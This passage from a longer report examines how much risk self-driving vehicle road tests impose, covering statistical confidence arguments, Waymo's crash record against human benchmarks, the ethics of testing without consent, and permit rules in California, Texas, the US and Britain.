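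The first assumption is also hard to justify for a robotaxi. It may be reasonable to have some confidence that a simple machine in a mine has no dangerous faults, but nobody should expect perfection from an ADS that relies on machine learning in city traffic. Bishop and colleagues therefore allow "effective" freedom from faults, meaning a failure rate so low that it adds almost nothing to the risk over the period in question.

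In one example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car will have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident at each stage. Each new stage can be about three times as long as all previous driving combined. A company that drives one car for 10,000 kilometres in the first month can run three cars in the second month and nine in the third. It has then completed 13 vehicle-months, which justify another 39, or about 4.3 months with nine cars. This threefold rule is an approximation that holds for only about the first 100 vehicle-months, so the company needs stronger evidence before it can expand much further.

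The first car has no record of driving without a mishap, so the theorem guarantees only an 80% chance that it will complete its first month without one. The company requires 90% for every later stage.

### Koopman's objection

Koopman criticised three practices in *SCSC Talk* (2022), a seminar presentation: arguing from mishap-free miles, arguing that a vehicle is "probably perfect", and releasing software updates in phases. Koopman argues that all three expose other road users to undue risk while the company gathers its evidence. In the slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), Koopman calls "safety testing" without a driver unsafe and concludes that bootstrapping will not fix it.

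The theorem's own figures partly support this objection, because the method protects the public least at the start of testing, when the company knows least about its vehicle. Before the first mile, with t = 0.9, the chance of a mishap could be as high as 10%, however short the first stage is. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 50,000 miles of ordinary driving would carry about a 0.05% chance of a death. The theorem's upper limit for a first stage of that length is nearly 200 times higher. The limit falls to the human level for the same distance only once the fleet has driven about 2.4 million miles without a mishap and plans to drive another 2.4 million. This comparison is rough, because the human rate includes deaths that no change in the driver could have prevented.

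If ten companies each start driverless testing with a well-founded 90% confidence that their vehicle has no dangerous faults, about one of them will be running a vehicle that does, and its record will look as clean as the others' until somebody gets hurt.

In defence of Bishop and colleagues, these are worst cases, and a company that refuses to calculate the risk still takes it. A company can also use the mathematical limit to restrain a manager who wants to drive 10 million miles after 100,000 safe ones. The theorem guarantees only slightly more than t for such a large step, so the safe miles would have added almost nothing to the guarantee.

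Koopman's alternative is to bootstrap on the safety case. The company would build confidence in the claims that explain why the vehicle is safe, rather than treat the absence of crashes as the main evidence. One way to do this is to use the safety performance indicators (SPIs) in its safety case, which show when a claim no longer holds.

Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reported that Waymo cars had entered closed sections of freeway in construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. A company that counts only crashes would add such a drive to its clean mileage if the car hit nothing. If the company's safety case claims that the ADS recognises closed lanes, the same drive is evidence against that claim, and the company can act before a road worker gets hurt.

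This approach can detect problems much earlier, but it does not set a required number of miles. The company still has to decide how often it must test a claim before relying on it, and it can miss a hazard that none of its claims cover. There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

The two sides agree on more than Koopman's slides suggest. Bishop and colleagues say that the initial confidence must come from verification, simulation and tests on restricted sites, because driving cannot provide it. They would also prefer to count potential accidents as mishaps, and use actual crashes only because companies record them more reliably. They say their method fits the continuous monitoring that Koopman advocates, and they thank Koopman for comments on the paper. Koopman accepts that nobody can know how safe a vehicle is until it has driven at scale.

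They disagree about whether a company may use a calculated risk to the public as a reason to proceed. The calculation seems more useful for ruling out a stage than for justifying one. A company with a weak safety case should not test without a driver, even if the calculation allows it, and a company with a strong safety case should still keep the next stage within the limit the calculation sets.

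### When old miles stop counting

Both CBI and bootstrapping become unreliable when something changes between the miles already driven and the miles ahead. Developers change their software constantly, and moving to a new stage is also a change.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence survives. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. The company then moves to a second city, or replaces the software. The miles it needs next depend on how confident it is that the change has not made the vehicle less safe:

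| Confidence that the new city or version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80% confidence, the company needs more miles than it did the first time. This is because the assessor began the first city with direct 90% confidence in an excellent vehicle, but begins the second with only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the first. If there is also direct evidence about the new version, the assessor should use it.

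*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives an example in which clean driving by the old version increases confidence in the new one only until the old version has completed about 500 million trips or other units of driving. After that, further clean driving reduces confidence. A very long clean record suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, which makes it hard for the new version to be no worse. In the least favourable case, almost all the remaining probability falls on the possibility that the old version is excellent and the new one is unsafe.

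They remove this effect with a stricter condition, called unconditional improvement. The assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse must not depend on the old version's true failure rate. Adding an independent safety monitor that can only stop the car might qualify, if engineers can show that it creates no new dangers. A rewrite that makes left turns quicker would not, because it trades some caution for performance.

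However many miles the old version has driven, the guaranteed confidence in the new version immediately after the change cannot exceed the company's confidence that the change did no harm. If that is 90% and the company needs 95%, it must drive the new version. With Zhao and colleagues' failure rates, the theorem's formula gives 69 million new miles, even if the old version had driven a billion. If the company is 99% confident that the change did no harm, it needs no new miles. Careful analysis of an update can therefore raise confidence more than years of driving with the old software.

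A good safety record may not carry over to a new environment, as Waymo found with closed freeway lanes. A summer of safe driving is also poor evidence of how a car will handle ice. Bishop and colleagues add that a single test car cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive.

Removing the safety driver is another change, so the company cannot simply count supervised miles as n when it plans its first driverless stage. It must first identify the interventions that prevented a crash and count them as mishaps.

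Failure records that don't separate types of failure also weaken the evidence. For the kind of safety monitor that Salako and Muhammad consider, recording needless interventions and missed dangers separately matters only after the first failure. In one of their cases, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before it first fails. An analysis that ignores the type of failure requires roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to restore the lost confidence, while an equally cautious analysis that takes the type into account requires about 10 trillion. If the assessor also cannot rule out that one type of failure is practically impossible, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

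Suppose each car's monitor makes ten decisions a second. A fleet of 4,000 cars running nonstop would make 10 billion decisions in about three days and 10 trillion in about eight years. A company that kept poor records could believe it had recovered from a failure within a week. Salako and Muhammad's results apply only between significant updates, and the software would change long before the eight years were over.

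### Why disengagement counts mislead

Disengagements happen much more often than crashes, so they provide data sooner, but their total can fall even as dangerous failures increase. Suppose a company reports 100 disengagements in 100,000 miles one year and 20 over the same distance the next. In the first year, 95 were for hesitation or uncomfortable braking and 5 prevented a crash. In the second year, 10 of the 20 prevented a crash, so drivers caught twice as many dangerous failures even though total disengagements fell by 80%.

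The true risk could be even higher, because the count leaves out dangers that neither the ADS nor the driver noticed and that caused no harm only by luck. Zhao and colleagues add that disengagements may fall because safety drivers pay less attention as the ADS improves.

A downward trend in disengagements also describes a series of software versions, most of them improvements, whereas the safety decision concerns the latest one. If the newest update has made the vehicle worse, a model fitted to the trend will not reflect this until the failures start. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports. The models could predict future disengagements well, but the researchers recommend using them to plan tests, not to decide whether a vehicle is safe.

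Each disengagement is still valuable because it can help engineers find a fault. A company should report how many disengagements would have led to a crash, how severe those crashes would have been and how many planted faults its drivers missed. The total number of disengagements should not by itself decide whether the programme advances.

### Rules for advancing, pausing and going back

For the decision to advance, Koopman and Wagner proposed a "positive trust balance" in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (2020). They accept that a company cannot prove before release that its vehicle is safer than a human driver, so they look for reasons to trust the company to manage the uncertainty. It should be able to answer yes to four questions:

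- Is the vehicle as safe as anyone can currently measure?
- Has the company applied enough engineering rigour, such as by following demanding safety standards?
- Does it have a reliable way to learn from what happens on the road?
- Does it have a transparent safety culture?

There is no pass mark, and a company could answer yes to the first question simply by measuring very little. The questions work best if a company must satisfy all of them, so excellent simulation results should not make up for managers who never watch the safety drivers' videos.

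A company that meets these conditions can use the bootstrapping formula to limit the size of the next stage. With t = 0.9, it can keep the chance of a mishap below 1% by limiting the next stage to little more than a quarter of the clean, comparable miles driven so far. The company should write down this limit, its definition of a mishap and the evidence for t before the stage begins. It should also change one thing at a time where it can. If it adds night driving, freeways and new software in the same week, it will struggle to identify the cause of any new problem.

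Some events should stop the expansion or reverse it:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An SPI crosses its threshold | Pause expansion until engineers know whether the claim is false |
| The ADS causes a serious crash, or nearly does | Stop that kind of driving and reset the clean mileage to zero |
| An update could affect safety | Start with a few cars, and count old miles only as far as the analysis of the change supports |
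| The fleet enters a new city, season or type of road | Return to a safety driver or a small mileage cap |
| A fault returns after the company has fixed it | Withdraw from the conditions where it occurs, and explain why the earlier tests missed it |

A safety performance indicator (SPI) can allow for rare events. A post on Koopman's blog, *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), gives the example of a company that has budgeted for one incident of a certain type in 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the company expected, so staff have to look at the whole fleet's record before deciding that the claim is false.

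A company can go back a stage without closing its service. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo changed the approved conditions for its whole fleet to exclude more situations in which its cars might meet a flooded, faster road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The change was well targeted, but a month later several Waymo cars ran into floodwater in Atlanta, and the company paused service in the whole city. A company that narrows its operation should also set an SPI for the narrower limits, and be ready to go back further if they do not work.

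## Is it fair to put road users at risk without their consent?

Staged deployment limits how many people a faulty ADS can hurt, but the cyclists, pedestrians and drivers around the test vehicles still bear part of the risk. No company asks for their consent. Supporters of road testing usually justify this by pointing to the lives they expect self-driving vehicles to save.

### The argument from benefit

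Their argument has four premises:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people.
2. Self-driving vehicles will kill fewer.
3. Testing on public roads brings those vehicles into use sooner.
4. A large enough benefit later justifies exposing people to some risk now, even without their consent.

If all four premises are true, companies are right to take the risk. People rarely state the fourth, although much of the disagreement is about it. *The Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Dawid, 2018) collected reactions to the Tempe crash. The industry argued that it had a moral duty to get the cars on the road quickly, while John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected to companies "using you and me as human guinea pigs".

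The first premise is hard to dispute, since about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Supporters often add that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. An ADS will not prevent all of those crashes, because it makes errors of its own.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled what happens if the next two premises are true. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios:

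| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars reach 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The late cars are much safer on their first day, but they arrive 20 years later. Kalra and Groves expect an ADS to improve faster when it drives more miles, so in their projection the early cars are already about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and early release saved more lives in the long run in all of them. Kalra's husband ran Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.

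As RAND explains, users of the model supply assumptions about how quickly people will buy the cars and how quickly the cars will improve, and the model calculates the deaths that follow. If a user assumes that cars improve mainly through widespread use, waiting will almost certainly appear to cause more deaths.

The model also assumes that the car is already 10% safer than a human driver, but a company testing a prototype doesn't know whether its car is that safe. The result is a good reason not to hold back a fairly safe car until it is perfect, but it gives little help in deciding how much danger to accept while testing whether a car is fairly safe.

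To apply the same reasoning to testing, suppose that widespread automated driving would eventually prevent 20,000 American deaths a year, or about 55 a day. Over 100 million miles, a test fleet with three times the human death rate would kill about two more people than human drivers would. If the testing brought widespread use forward by a single day, it would save far more people than it killed. But a company could also use this reasoning to drop a precaution that would save one life, if the precaution delayed widespread use by an hour, so the argument would justify a reckless test programme almost as easily as a careful one.

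A precaution at one company rarely delays the whole industry, and a death can delay it by much more than an hour. Uber and Cruise each lost its programme after a crash involving a pedestrian. Kalra herself warned that a backlash could "grind the industry to a halt", and thought cars should probably be somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect when released. A company that cites the lives it will save should therefore compare its test with a safer version of the same test, as well as with no testing.

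### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo has the best public record for testing the second premise. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
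|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

These percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death, and that human drivers would have been in about 58. The standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, of which there were about 183, the same method gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. Neither range accounts for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

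Waymo builds the benchmark from police records and adjusts it to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it compares Waymo with the traffic around it rather than with a sober person in a new car. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than human drivers in general.

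IIHS, the insurers' research institute, made an independent comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles, with human drivers in the same urban areas. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference:

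| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall result is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers. The study relies on Waymo for mileage data and crash descriptions, though the law requires Waymo to report the crashes.

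The size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 used in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's injury rate is lower than both benchmarks, by 90% for its own and 76% for the IIHS one.

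A different human benchmark can also reverse the conclusion. Cruise announced that its driverless cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Its benchmark for the human drivers was one crash every 15,414 miles, and Chen and Shladover suspected that the researchers behind it had counted some crashes twice. When Chen and Shladover used Uber's reports to the state instead, Cruise had the higher crash rate.

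Empty cars make the injury figures harder to interpret. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used crash reports from all operators and found an injury in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar human ones. The figure for driverless cars with passengers was 44%, so empty seats explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, which is a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain the whole advantage.

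The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo does not compare fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. At that rate, human drivers would have about six in 271 million miles, and a fleet that had two could still have done better by chance.

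These figures also don't show that other companies' cars are safe. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not the miles they drive, so IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how often the other companies' cars crash. Jang's method doesn't need mileage data and can include every operator, but it compares only the mix of crashes, not how often they happen.

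The comparisons also cover only cars that Waymo already considered ready to drive without a human driver. They support the premise that a mature ADS can be safer than human drivers, but they do not show how much danger the public faced while Waymo was developing its system, or would face if a new company started testing now.

### Who bears the risk

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving argued in 2017 that governments should license self-driving vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept this condition, called a positive risk balance, as necessary but not sufficient, because a lower total can hide greater harm to one group. They cite a researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which saves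 900 lives overall but shifts risk onto people who never chose to ride in it.

Waymo's current figures do not suggest that it has shifted harm in this way. It reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark and 86% fewer with cyclists. The IIHS ratio of 1.19 for cyclists is less favorable, but it is based on only three crashes and is consistent with anything from a large reduction to a large increase. A small test fleet would have even fewer crashes to count, so it could put cyclists at greater risk for years before the increase showed up in its statistics.

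Koopman and Widen question whether companies should test prototypes in disadvantaged areas, where injured residents may receive less compensation. People with low earnings, for example, can usually claim less for lost income, so their injuries cost the company less. A company may have good technical reasons to test in a poor district, but it should not choose one because crashes there would cost it less.

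Testing also exposes people near the vehicle to danger now to make others safer later, and nobody can guarantee that the technology will work or that the company will survive. Many of the people exposed may eventually benefit from safer traffic, but a pedestrian killed in a test will not. The company may still profit, and unlike the pedestrian, its passengers chose to ride.

Koopman and Widen also argue that a good overall record cannot excuse negligence. A court would not forgive a driver who ran a red light and killed someone just because the driver had saved other lives, and they want the same rule for computer drivers. This is the clearest limit on the argument from benefit, because the benefits of automated driving do not explain why a company omitted an ordinary precaution that could have prevented a death.

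Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* develops this into a set of separate minimum standards. A vehicle must be no worse overall than comparable human-driven ones, must not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, and must avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would. It must also obey traffic laws unless it has a good reason not to. Excellent performance on one standard cannot make up for failing another. Koopman gives special attention to "risk hot spots", patterns of incidents with something in common, such as driving past stopped school buses.

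These standards would catch problems that don't show up in a crash rate, but a strict rule against increasing any group's risk could keep a vehicle off the road even if it would save many more people in other groups. Koopman accepts that his approach might save somewhat fewer lives at first. His essay also discusses both what the public will accept and what is right, without always separating them. People may be more upset by a robotaxi that hits a child than by several deaths caused by human drivers, but that reaction alone does not show that the robotaxi should not have been on the road.

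### The comparison with medical research

Medicine has a longer history of exposing people to risk to help others later. In a 2023 talk, a questioner asked Koopman whether self-driving cars should be treated like medicines, which companies must prove before selling, or like software, which they can fix afterwards. According to the notes published with *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023), Koopman answered that other road users "did not sign up" for the risk, and that companies could not justify increasing it to move faster.

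Medical trials have four safeguards that road tests could copy to different degrees:

| Safeguard | Medical trial | Road test |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Participants normally agree after researchers explain the risks | Staff and passengers can agree, but people in the street cannot |
| Ethics review | A committee outside the research team can reject the plan | The company's own managers often make the ethical judgement |
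| Stopping rules | In many large trials, an independent committee watches the results and can recommend stopping | The company usually writes and applies its own rules |
| Compensation | Rules vary by country, and the EU requires arrangements to compensate injured participants | An injured person usually has to make an insurance claim or sue |

Individual consent is hard to require for tests on public roads. A test car may pass thousands of people in a day, and a resident who refuses to take part cannot easily avoid every street it uses. If each resident had a veto, one refusal could end a test that everybody else wanted.

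The risk to each resident may also be very small. Waymo's benchmark implies about 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. If a test fleet with the same rate drove 100,000 miles a year in a district of 50,000 people, each resident's average chance of being hurt as a pedestrian would be about 1 in 1.5 million a year. If the fleet were ten times as dangerous, that chance would be about 1 in 150,000, and the district could expect one injury every three years. Asking 50,000 people to sign a consent form seems excessive at the lower risk, and at the higher risk the company should not be testing there even with their consent.

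Medical ethics already allows some research without consent. American rules let a committee waive consent if a study adds no more than "minimal risk", roughly the level of risk in everyday life, and researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. Researchers can also test emergency treatments on unconscious patients under stricter conditions, which include consulting the community beforehand. But those patients must stand to benefit directly from the treatment, and a pedestrian gets no such benefit from a passing test car. The rule on minimal risk is therefore the better model for road tests.

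Road tests differ from medical trials in other ways too. Researchers know who is in a medical trial and can follow their health, whereas a company may never learn that its car frightened a cyclist into a kerb. A drug also stays the same during a trial, while an automated driving system may change every few weeks, so a review committee would have to decide which updates needed a new review. Outside review is therefore harder to organise for road tests, but still necessary. Stopping rules and compensation are easier to apply, because neither requires the company to identify everyone at risk in advance.

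### Do ordinary drivers need consent?

Supporters can reply that every driver puts other people at risk without asking them, and that learners are allowed to practise in traffic. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra compared self-driving cars to new drivers, who "need to be on the road to become good drivers". If road testing were wrong because pedestrians hadn't consented to it, driving lessons would seem to be wrong too.

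Most drivers impose risk on others and accept it from them, and most were once learners themselves. This exchange is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that all unconsented risk is wrong. It is a less convincing defence of a particular test programme, because a company that tests cars does not share the physical danger in the same way. The exchange is imperfect among people as well, since some pedestrians never drive, but they still benefit from buses, deliveries and ambulances.

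Koopman adds that society tolerates young drivers because they are a fairly small share of traffic and usually improve within a few years. Other drivers also compensate for many of their mistakes. A fleet of cars that all drove like 18-year-olds could make a city more dangerous for a long time. A software fault can also affect every car in a fleet on the same day, unlike a learner's bad habit, which affects one car.

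Learners may drive only with supervision and insurance, and they are still responsible for driving carelessly. Under British law, the standard for self-driving vehicles is based on "careful and competent" human drivers, not learners. The comparison with learners therefore supports supervised testing, but not lowering the safety standard for everyone nearby.

### Terms that both sides could accept

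People who want automated driving soon need road tests to go ahead without years of delay. Their critics want the company, not the people around its cars, to pay for that speed. Both could reasonably accept a test programme that meets these conditions:

- The company can say what it needs to learn on the road and why it cannot learn it in private.
- Evidence gathered beforehand shows that the ADS and its safety driver together should be no more dangerous than careful human drivers on the same streets.
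- The company checks the risk to pedestrians, cyclists, children and other vulnerable groups separately, and knows of no group that the test would make less safe.
- It takes every precaution that would prevent harm at reasonable cost, even if its average crash rate is already low.
- Somebody outside the company can stop the test, under rules that both have agreed in advance.
- Residents know about the test and can report problems, and the company publishes its crashes and mileage, including miles with a safety driver.
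- The company pays promptly for injuries its vehicles cause, without making the victim prove which part of the software failed.

The second and third conditions are the hardest to meet, because a new test fleet has driven too few miles to prove either. To check the risk to cyclists, the company could stage many close passes and sudden turns on a closed course instead of waiting for crashes to reveal a problem. Publishing mileage would be easy by comparison, and would let outsiders check companies other than Waymo.

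Someone who counts only total deaths might still allow a test that was slightly more dangerous than ordinary driving but likely to save many lives later, while Koopman would not. Companies should rarely face that choice, since they can usually slow the car, add a second crew member or test on a quieter street first. A company that says it has no safer option should have to show that it has tried these.

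## Who permits road tests, and how do they check them?

A company planning a road test usually wants it to go ahead, so someone else needs to check whether it should. Who checks, and when, depends on where the test takes place. California officials review evidence before the first drive, while officials elsewhere may learn of a fault only after a crash.

| Place | Who decides | Evidence before the test | What the company reports | Who can stop it |
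|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | State DMV | Closed-course tests and a safety case, then supervised miles before driverless testing | Crashes, system failures, hard braking, stranded cars and mileage | State DMV |
| Texas | State DMV, for commercial driverless vehicles only | The company's own statement that it meets the requirements | Crashes, to the federal regulator | State DMV |
| United States as a whole | Nobody | None | Crashes | Federal regulator, if it finds a safety defect |
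| Britain, with a safety driver | The company | A safety case, under a voluntary code | Crashes, as for any driver | Police, under ordinary traffic law |
| Britain, driverless pilot | National government, and Transport for London in the capital | Vehicle approval, safety evidence and operating plans | Monitoring data and incidents | National government |
| China | City and provincial authorities | Closed-site tests | Serious crashes and regular progress reports | The same authorities |
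| European Union | Each national government | Varies by country | Varies by country | National authorities |

### California's three permits

To get the first of California's three permits, for testing with a safety driver, a company pays $3,600 to cover up to ten cars and shows that it could pay $5 million in damages. It also describes its safety case, for which the California DMV lists 14 topics, including fleet maintenance, cybersecurity and what the car does after a crash. Four of the topics apply only when there is no safety driver. Staff check within ten working days that the application is complete. They then review its content and may consult outside experts.

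Safety drivers need a licence with a clean recent record and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. Their training must match their experience to the maturity of the ADS, which is sensible because drivers' attention fades as failures become rarer. But the rules for cars do not require a camera facing the driver, a second crew member or a limit on shifts, so a company could still repeat most of the mistakes Uber made in Tempe.

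Before testing without a driver, a company must complete 50,000 supervised miles across the whole operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive. It must be able to answer a call from the emergency services within 30 seconds, and must direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. It must also tell local authorities which roads it will use, when, and with how many vehicles, but they have no power to refuse.

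Deployment requires another 50,000 miles. The DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", but it does not define that phrase, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). This leaves room for judgement about new technology, but companies cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough, and residents cannot easily tell whether the DMV has been strict.

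A company with a driverless testing permit needs new approval from the DMV, and normally 25,000 more supervised miles, for any of seven changes. These include a new area, a new type of road, different hours and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. New software is not on the list, so a company may not need approval to rewrite how its cars turn left across traffic.

Test companies must now file monthly reports that list each time a safety driver took over because of a system failure, even if a simulation suggests that the car would not have crashed. The reports must also cover hard braking on faster roads, driverless cars stranded in a traffic lane, and mileage. They should be more useful than the old disengagement counts, but "system failure" is somewhat open to interpretation. The DMV defines it as a malfunction that prevents the ADS from driving reliably. If the software misread a pedestrian,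 as in Tempe, but nothing had broken, one company might report the takeover and another might not.

The DMV can refuse, restrict, suspend or revoke a permit. It normally gives 15 days' notice before a suspension, but it must act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely before it could finish investigating. It made this finding about Waymo in November 2026, five days after one of the company's cars tried to pass highway patrol vehicles. Waymo can still test on freeways with a safety driver (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). In effect, the company has gone back one stage on freeways.

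Koopman called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). But the ban came late. CBS News reported that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and a set of fixes, so the DMV had already accepted, or at least not prevented, Waymo's return to freeways with an unsolved fault.

Some companies think the rules go too far. Covington reports that the California DMV rejected complaints that the state's definition of a safety case is broader than the industry's. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, has threatened to sue, and some federal politicians want to override the rules.

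### Texas and the lighter approach

For years Texas let companies run driverless vehicles without a state permit, provided the vehicles were insured, could obey traffic law and carried a data recorder. A 2025 law also requires companies to get state authorisation before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a driver. To get it, a company mainly has to state that its vehicles meet the legal requirements and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with them. The state does not set a minimum mileage or review a safety case before granting authorisation, but it can suspend the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

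Companies can start sooner under this system. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that driverless trucking advanced in Texas while California's old rules barred heavy trucks. California now allows them but requires 500,000 miles of driving at each testing stage.

Nobody has shown that either state's system produces fewer crashes. The practical difference is that when something goes wrong, California's DMV should already have a description of how the company tests its software and responds to a crash, whereas Texas officials may have to ask for it.

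### The federal government

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, does not issue permits for road tests. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, such as those for brakes and airbags. Chen and Shladover explain that none of these standards covers how an ADS drives, because this does not fall clearly within the traditional role of either federal or state regulators. NHTSA can force a recall if it finds a safety defect, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

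The main source of information for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is its Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is driving or within 30 seconds after it stops. A company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Companies report many of the less serious crashes monthly.

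Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update after ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* give three reasons for the change: companies had to keep staff available at weekends, NHTSA often took several days to follow up, and companies usually contacted NHTSA themselves after a noteworthy crash. NHTSA estimates that complying with the order now takes companies about 19,000 hours a year, down from 31,000.

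The argument about paperwork is fair, but it relies on companies to disclose problems voluntarily, and a fleet with a dangerous fault can drive a long way in five days. The order also covers only crashes. Waymo did not have to report the incident in the November construction closure because its cars hit nothing.

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme called AV STEP. An independent assessor would have checked each participating company's safety case and safety management system, and the company would have reported more data. In return, the company could have obtained exemptions from vehicle standards written for human drivers. The programme's weakness was that a company with a poor safety case could have stayed out.

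A new administration took office five days after the proposal appeared. In April it announced an AV Framework, whose principles Sedgwick (2025) lists as safety, the removal of unnecessary regulation and commercial deployment. The framework's first measures were the looser crash-reporting rules and easier exemptions for American-built vehicles, neither of which required an independent assessor.

Companies can still publish a voluntary safety self-assessment, but Covington says these tend to be high-level descriptions and that NHTSA does not approve or comment on them. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, as introduced in the House of Representatives, would make safety cases compulsory nationwide. Its effect would depend on whether NHTSA has enough expert staff to review the safety cases and the power to act on what they find.

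### Britain's pilot scheme and the 2024 Act

A company does not need a special permit to test in Britain with a safety driver. The vehicle must be roadworthy and insured, and the driver must obey the law and be ready to take control. The government asks for a safety case in its code of practice, but the code is not binding. The London trials with drivers on board run on this basis.

Driverless operation is much more tightly controlled. Mondaq's guide to the 2026 pilot scheme describes three approvals:

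- The vehicle must have technical approval and appear on the government's list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves.
- The operator needs a vehicle special order, which exempts the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a car unattended with its engine running. The operator has to show what it will do instead to keep people safe, and that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.
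- A service with paying passengers needs a further permit. The operator must show that it is financially sound and provide plans for operation, safety and incidents.

In London, the passenger permit also requires the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, so a company could satisfy the national government and still be unable to carry passengers there. The authority's commissioner, Andy Lord, has indicated that no self-driving vehicle operating in Britain meets the city's requirements.

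The pilot is a temporary step towards the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. It also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame.

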